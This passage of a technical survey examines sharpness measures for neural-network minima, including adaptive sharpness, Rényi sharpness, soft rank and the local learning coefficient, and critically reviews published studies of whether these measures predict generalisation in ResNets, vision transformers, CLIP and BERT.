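Adaptive sharpness doesn't change under rescaling, but it can change under the other symmetries of attention. For example, rotating the query and key vectors together can change the trace of H_a but not the trace of H. Suppose an attention score is q·k with q = k = (1, 0), its target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The traces of H and H_a are both 2. Rotating both vectors by 45° gives q = k ≈ (0.71, 0.71) and the same score. The trace of H is still 2, but the trace of H_a falls to 1.

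It also does not remove the effect of confidence. Take a two-class classifier with a single weight w, whose output on its one training example is w. The adaptive curvature is w²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It is 0.197 at w = 1 and 0.0045 at w = 10, so the more confident network looks 43 times as flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also compute a version with normalised outputs, which divides each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes. Multiplying the last layer by a constant then has no effect. (With only two classes this goes too far. The normalised outputs always differ by exactly 2, so the local curvature is zero for every network.)

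### Relative flatness and other geometries

Petzka and colleagues proposed relative flatness in 2021, a measure computed for a single layer. For every pair of units in the layer, the dot product of their incoming weight vectors is multiplied by the trace of the Hessian block that links them, and the results are summed. Rescaling the layer by c multiplies the dot products by c² and divides the Hessian blocks by c², so relative flatness doesn't change. In the two-weight network, it is w₁²w₂² = 1 for either layer, at any scaling.

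The Fisher-Rao norm combines weights and curvature into one number for the whole network, w·Fw. F is the Fisher matrix, the covariance of the gradients when we draw the labels from the network's own predictions. Rescaling changes w and F in opposite ways, so w·Fw stays the same. It also stays the same when we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the queries and keys of an attention layer, so the norm is unchanged by more symmetries than adaptive sharpness is.

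We can also get invariance by changing how we measure distance. *Flatness After All?* points out that curvature depends on the choice of a matrix G, which sets the squared length of a step d to d·Gd. At a minimum, the Hessian for that choice of G is G⁻¹H. A change of coordinates with Jacobian J turns H into JᵀHJ and G into JᵀGJ, so the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H stay the same.

But the choice of G can determine whether sharp or flat minima are better. If d·Gd is the mean squared change in the loss on individual examples when the parameters change by d, the expected error of the trained network falls as the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H rise, so sharp minima are better. If G is the Fisher matrix and H equals it, G⁻¹H is the identity and all networks are equally sharp, so a measure can be invariant and still uninformative. In the setting of *Flatness After All?*, H equals the Fisher matrix when the network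 is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Da Silva and colleagues use such a geometry for transformers. They treat all weight settings connected by attention's symmetries as a single point, and measure sharpness within a ball, where the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. They argue that adaptive sharpness does poorly on transformers because it accounts for only a few of these symmetries.

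### Rényi sharpness

*Rényi Sharpness* measures how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions and ignores how large it is. Divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and choose an order α, a positive number other than 1. The effective number of eigenvalues is

n_α = (Σpᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)),

and Rényi sharpness is −log n_α. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, n_α is k for every order. A high value of n_α means an even spectrum, which counts as flat.

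For α = 2, n_α is the squared trace divided by the squared Frobenius norm, so the same random probes give both parts. Other orders can give very different answers. For the earlier spectrum, with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001:

| Order α | Effective number of eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 911,000 |
| 1.5 | about 11,000 |
| 2 | about 1,200 |

A low order mostly counts the bulk, and a high order gives more weight to the outliers.

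Estimating n_α requires the sum of the eigenvalues' α-th powers, which stochastic Lanczos quadrature provides. *Rényi Sharpness* uses 100 probes with 15 steps each, on 1,000 to 2,000 training images, and replaces negative eigenvalues with their absolute values. The resulting estimates are doubtful at low orders, where small eigenvalues can dominate the sum. By the rule of thumb from language models, 15 steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ_max/225, or 0.04 in this example. At α = 0.5, 99.9% of the sum comes from the million eigenvalues of 0.001, which are well below that limit.

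The invariance is also narrower than that of adaptive sharpness. Multiplying a layer by a constant multiplies all the eigenvalues of that layer's Hessian by the same factor, so their shares of the total stay the same. *Rényi Sharpness* states that the shares do not stay the same for the Hessian of the whole network. In the earlier linear network with 100 inputs, moving from equal lengths to equal gradient noise lowers the effective number at α = 2 from 99 to 3.9.

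Rescaling each hidden unit by a separate factor can change even the one-layer version. Suppose a layer has two units, each with one incoming weight and each active on a different example. If their outgoing weights are both 1, the layer's two eigenvalues are equal and the effective number is 2. Rescaling the units so that their outgoing weights become 0.1 and 10 lowers the effective number to almost exactly 1 without changing the network's outputs.

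The paper proves two bounds on the test loss that fall as the entropy, log n_α, rises, but only slightly. For a layer with a million weights, the entropy lies between 0 and 13.8. The first bound divides it by the number of weights, so the entropy can change the relevant term by at most 0.0014%. In the second bound, with 50,000 training examples, it can lower the limit on the test loss by at most 0.008. In deriving the first bound, the proof also treats the trace as a constant because rescaling can give it any value. But the same rescaling changes the volume that multiplies the trace, and their product stays the same. The bounds therefore give little support to Rényi sharpness, and the case for it has to come from its correlations with generalisation.

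### Soft rank and the local learning coefficient

The soft rank of the Hessian counts the directions in which the data, rather than weight decay, determine the weights. With weight-decay strength γ, it is

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ).

In the soft rank, a Hessian eigenvalue much larger than γ counts as nearly 1, and one much smaller counts as nearly 0. This measure comes from the Takeuchi estimate of the generalisation gap, Tr(H⁻¹C)/N, where H is the Hessian and C is the gradient covariance. Weight decay adds γ to every eigenvalue of H. For a calibrated network, under the assumptions of *Flatness After All?*, C equals the Hessian without weight decay, and the estimate becomes the soft rank divided by N.

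Rescaling can change the soft rank only within limits. In the two-weight network with γ = 0.1, the soft rank is 0.95 at (1, 1) and 0.999 at (10, 0.1), and it cannot exceed 1. As γ goes to zero, the soft rank becomes the ordinary rank of H, which rescaling cannot change. *Flatness After All?* also argues that weight decay removes the rescaling problem, because rescaled copies of a network have different penalties.

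For uncalibrated networks, the estimate needs another factor, roughly the network's squared error divided by its uncertainty. We can't estimate this factor from training data, because in an overfitted network it is close to zero on the training examples, where the network is right and confident, but can be very large on new examples, where the network is often wrong and still confident. Without test data, we can therefore compute only the soft rank part of the estimate.

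*Flatness After All?* tests this on small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using the Fisher matrix in place of H. The soft rank had a τ of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the top eigenvalue. A block-diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix, with one block per layer, needs less computation and gave the soft rank a τ of 0.78.

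The comparison favours the soft rank in two ways. It pools networks trained on different data sets and with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 examples, and these differences change the gap for reasons unrelated to curvature. The soft rank also depends directly on γ, which differs between the networks, so it contains information about the training settings that the trace lacks. A fairer test would compare networks trained with the same data and weight decay.

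The local learning coefficient, from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, extends counting directions to minima where the Hessian is singular, meaning that some of its eigenvalues are zero. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like a power of ε as ε shrinks (apart from logarithmic factors), and the coefficient is that power. For an ordinary quadratic minimum with n weights it is n/2, and for a smooth valley it is half the rank of the Hessian. In the two-weight network it is ½ everywhere on the hyperbola, including at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The coefficient can also distinguish minima that the Hessian cannot. For example, the losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, but their coefficients are ¼ and ⅙. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the coefficient unchanged. For real networks, researchers have to estimate it by sampling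 weights around the trained ones, and the result can depend on the sampler's settings.

The table compares what the measures ignore. The last column is about inserting an invertible matrix between the queries and keys.

| Measure | One factor per layer | One factor per hidden unit | A matrix in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_max, trace and Frobenius norm of H | Changes | Changes | Only rotations have no effect |
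| The same numbers for H_a | No effect | No effect | Changes, even for rotations |
| Relative flatness of one layer | No effect | No effect for the layer's own units | No effect in the query and key layers |
| Fisher-Rao norm | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rényi sharpness of one layer | No effect | Changes | Only rotations have no effect |
| Soft rank | Limited change | Limited change | Limited change |

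### Adaptive sharpness on transformers

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on models much closer to current practice than the small networks used in earlier rankings. They mostly compared it with test error, so a positive τ means flatter networks did better. They also tested the models on data that differ from the training data (distribution shift), such as drawings instead of photographs.

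| Networks | What varied | τ with ordinary test error | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and stochastic depth, fine-tuning rate | Near zero or negative | Negative without normalised outputs |
| 72 CLIP models, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation | Did not identify the best models | Consistently negative |
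| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI | Random seed only | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixing of images | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version | No clear trend |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | −0.68 without normalised outputs | No clear trend |

Test error varied widely across the 56 ImageNet transformers, from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalised outputs, the models formed two clusters by sharpness, those trained with dropout or stochastic depth (which randomly skips layers) and those trained without. The clusters did not differ consistently in test error. Without normalised outputs, the flattest models tended to have the highest test errors. Sharpness measured at other radii, or as an average instead of a worst case, predicted test error no better.

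The 50 BERT models provide the cleanest evidence because they didn't differ in any training setting that could affect both sharpness and accuracy. They all did about equally well on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But on one part of HANS, which tests whether models rely on shallow cues, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness predicted almost none of this variation.

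The ImageNet models did not fit their training data perfectly, so their worst-case sharpness could partly reflect the gradient instead of curvature. The CIFAR-10 experiment addresses this by keeping only networks with at most 1% training error. Sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and image mixing, but not across these groups, which is why the overall correlations are so low. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within a group, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold often had the same error. None of the settings supported either the strong claim, that sharpness ranks networks by how well they generalise, or the weak claim, that the flattest networks generalise well.

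### Adaptive sharpness follows the learning rate

In the CIFAR-10 networks, higher learning rates gave lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixing. So the measure removes differences in scale between layers but still varies with the learning rate, as λ_max and the trace do. A high learning rate often improves generalisation when a ResNet is trained from scratch, so flatness appears to predict generalisation in that setting.

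Fine-tuning reverses this. CLIP learned its features from a data set much larger than ImageNet, and these features hold up well under distribution shift. A high learning rate changes them more, and the resulting network is flatter but does worse on unusual images. This plausibly explains the negative correlations for CLIP without requiring sharpness itself to be helpful.

Earlier studies also varied batch size, momentum and weight decay. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that in networks with normalisation layers, these settings all largely control the amount of noise in training. If so, a measure that tracks this noise can predict generalisation when any of these settings is varied, without capturing several different causes of good generalisation.

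Part of the failure may also come from using the wrong measure for the data. In the diagonal linear network, the signal determines whether the adaptive trace or the adaptive top eigenvalue predicts generalisation better. The same may be true for ImageNet, and we don't know which measure suits it.

### Choosing a parameter by its correlation

*Rényi Sharpness* reports strong correlations between its measure and generalisation where adaptive sharpness had failed, including on the same 56 ImageNet transformers and 72 CLIP models. It also reports strong correlations for ResNets and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, even when the networks differ in augmentation and image mixing.

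However, *Rényi Sharpness* predicts test loss minus training loss, while Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly predict test error. A network with 20% training error and 30% test error has a smaller gap than one with 1% and 25%, but it makes more mistakes on new data. Strong augmentation often produces this kind of difference. A measure that predicts the gap well can therefore still rank networks incorrectly by test error.

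A second problem is that the paper tried up to 37 values of α between 0.0001 and 3 and reported the one with the highest correlation. For the sharpness measures from SAM and ASAM, it likewise chose the best of 13 radii on each task. The reported correlations are therefore the highest each measure reached on networks whose generalisation gaps were already known, and they do not show how well it would predict the gaps of new networks.

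For a measure unrelated to the generalisation gap, τ across 56 networks has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 13 independent measures like this would have an average τ of about 0.15. Neighbouring radii or orders give similar rankings, so the real inflation from chance is probably smaller. Selection alone can't make a useless measure look very strong, but it can exaggerate a moderate correlation. It can also hide the fact that some orders make τ negative, because those orders never appear in the result. Rényi sharpness had more settings to choose from than its competitors, and the paper also computes it for each layer separately.

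The paper gives some evidence that the order isn't arbitrary. It argues from the shape of a layer's spectrum that the order α should be below 1 if there is a group of medium-sized eigenvalues between the bulk and the outliers, and above 1 otherwise. The best order was on the expected side of 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%). The paper also finds that orders of 0.5 and 1.5 work well across tasks. It doesn't test the measure by fixing the order and the layer using one set of networks and then computing τ on another.

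Training results are only indirect evidence for these measures. ASAM was more accurate than SAM in six of seven comparisons on networks trained from scratch, usually by less than 0.4 percentage points, though by 1.9 on TinyImageNet. On a vision transformer fine-tuned for CIFAR-100, ASAM was 0.6 points less accurate. A training method based on Rényi sharpness was slightly more accurate than both in all of these comparisons. But it replaces the Hessian with squared gradient entries, and it perturbs the weights along the gradient, as SAM does, but by a different distance. Its results therefore don't show that an even Hessian spectrum improves generalisation.

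### Adding a second measure

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on more than sharpness, so Cheng and colleagues ask whether sharpness predicts generalisation better when combined with a measure of complexity. They avoid choosing a formula for the combination. Earlier rankings had multiplied or added the two in a fixed formula, with modest results.

If one network is both flatter and less complex than another, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of such pairs in which the flatter, less complex network has the larger gap. It excludes pairs in which one network is flatter and the other is less complex, because neither is then predicted to have the smaller gap.

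They use the trace and top eigenvalue of H_a, and two finite-scale versions. The finite-scale trace is the average of

[L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w)]/σ²,

where δ contains an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight. As σ goes to zero, this becomes half the trace of H_a. Their main results use σ = 0.5, so a typical weight changes by about half its size. This is no longer local curvature. If the output is a product of 18 weights, equals its target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, the finite-scale trace is 109 at σ = 0.5, while its limit for small σ is 9. Both values ignore rescaling.

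The simplest complexity measure is the length of the weight vector, which depends on rescaling. The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting the mean over classes. It depends only on what the network computes, so rescaling and other symmetries don't change it. Cheng and colleagues also tried the path norm and the spectral norm, which multiply weights across layers, but these were less consistent.

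For each architecture, about 50 networks were trained with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and the 24 to 58 whose training loss was at most 0.01 were kept. The table gives contradiction rates for the trace of H_a, with the small-σ limit first and the finite-scale version second.

| Networks | With weight length | With function norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% → 3.0% | 1.2% → 1.5% |
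| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 13.4% → 6.0% | 8.2% → 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% → 3.4% | 4.1% → 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 61.0% → 3.0% | 5.4% → 3.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.4% → 2.1% | 4.6% → 1.7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 39.8% → 7.0% | 40.6% → 9.4% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% → 40.0% | 27.7% → 31.3% |
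| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 24.5% → 39.5% | 16.7% → 12.8% |

Larger perturbations gave the largest improvements, mainly where the local trace did badly. Cheng and colleagues used the same σ for all architectures in this table, which is stricter than choosing the best value for each. Choosing between the trace and the top eigenvalue usually mattered less. In the ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the figure for the top eigenvalue with weight length fell from 33.0% to 6.0%.

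That comparison is imperfect because the two statistics use perturbations of different lengths. The finite-scale top eigenvalue uses a relative perturbation of total length σ, while the noise in the finite-scale trace is longer by a factor of about the square root of the number of weights, or around 3,300 for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights.

### What each measure does alone

Cheng and colleagues also tested each measure by itself, on all pairs of networks. A rate of 50% is then what guessing would give.

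| Networks | Local trace of H_a | Finite-scale trace | Finite-scale top eigenvalue | Function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| VGG-13 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 63.4% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 16.2% |
| VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 56.8% | 17.5% | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| WideResNet | 46.0% | 5.8% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
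| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 26.6% | 55.3% | 12.0% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation | 58.1% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 29.1% |
| Vision transformer without layer normalisation | 39.4% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 17.2% |

The local trace of H_a does worse than guessing in six of the eight rows, so being unaffected by rescaling is not enough to make a measure predict generalisation well. For the ordinary vision transformer, its 84.8% corresponds to a τ of about −0.7. The finite-scale trace does much better, with a τ of about 0.73 for ResNet-18. Used alone, it also beats the finite-scale top eigenvalue in seven rows, often by a wide margin, so the choice of statistic matters more here than in the paired results.

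Confidence could explain much of this pattern. As a network becomes more confident, its local curvature shrinks but the gap between its training and test loss can grow, so ranking networks by local curvature would put them in reverse order. The function norm measures the size of the outputs, which is close to measuring confidence, so it should predict this gap even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

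Measuring sharpness with large perturbations can reverse the ranking given by local curvature. In the classifier with a single weight, noise of half the weight's size raises the loss by about 0.024 at w = 1 and 0.06 at w = 10. The noise changes the weight's sign in about 2% of cases, and the loss is then large at w = 10 because the network is confident in the wrong answer. Compared with the network at w = 1, the network at w = 10 is 43 times as flat by local curvature but about two and a half times as sharp by the finite-scale measure.

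The paired results for ResNet-18 without batch normalisation fit this explanation. If two measures' errors were independent, we could calculate the pair's contradiction rate from their separate rates. For the local trace and weight length, this gives 49.8%, close to the 49.5% that Cheng and colleagues measured, so pairing them adds nothing beyond chance. For the local trace and the function norm, it gives 25%, but the measured rate is 4.1%, so local curvature is informative among networks ordered by the size of their outputs.

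Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because pairing the local trace with the function norm did not work well when AdamW replaced SGD. In the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained this way, the pair still contradicted 18% to 44% of the predictions, compared with 4% to 7% with the finite-scale trace.

Sharpness also combines better with the function norm than with weight length when a comparison mixes architectures. Across the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained with SGD, the finite-scale trace had a contradiction rate of 2.1% with the function norm and 29.9% with weight length. The function norm alone had a rate of 12.0% on all pairs, so sharpness can add information to a measure of the outputs. However, part of the drop from 12.0% to 2.1% comes from leaving out the pairs on which the two measures disagree.

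The results for the WideResNet without batch normalisation remain unexplained. Its lowest rate for any pairing was 27.7%, only slightly below the 29.1% for the function norm alone, and larger perturbations made the pairing with the function norm slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether explaining such networks requires better measurements of sharpness and complexity or a third factor.
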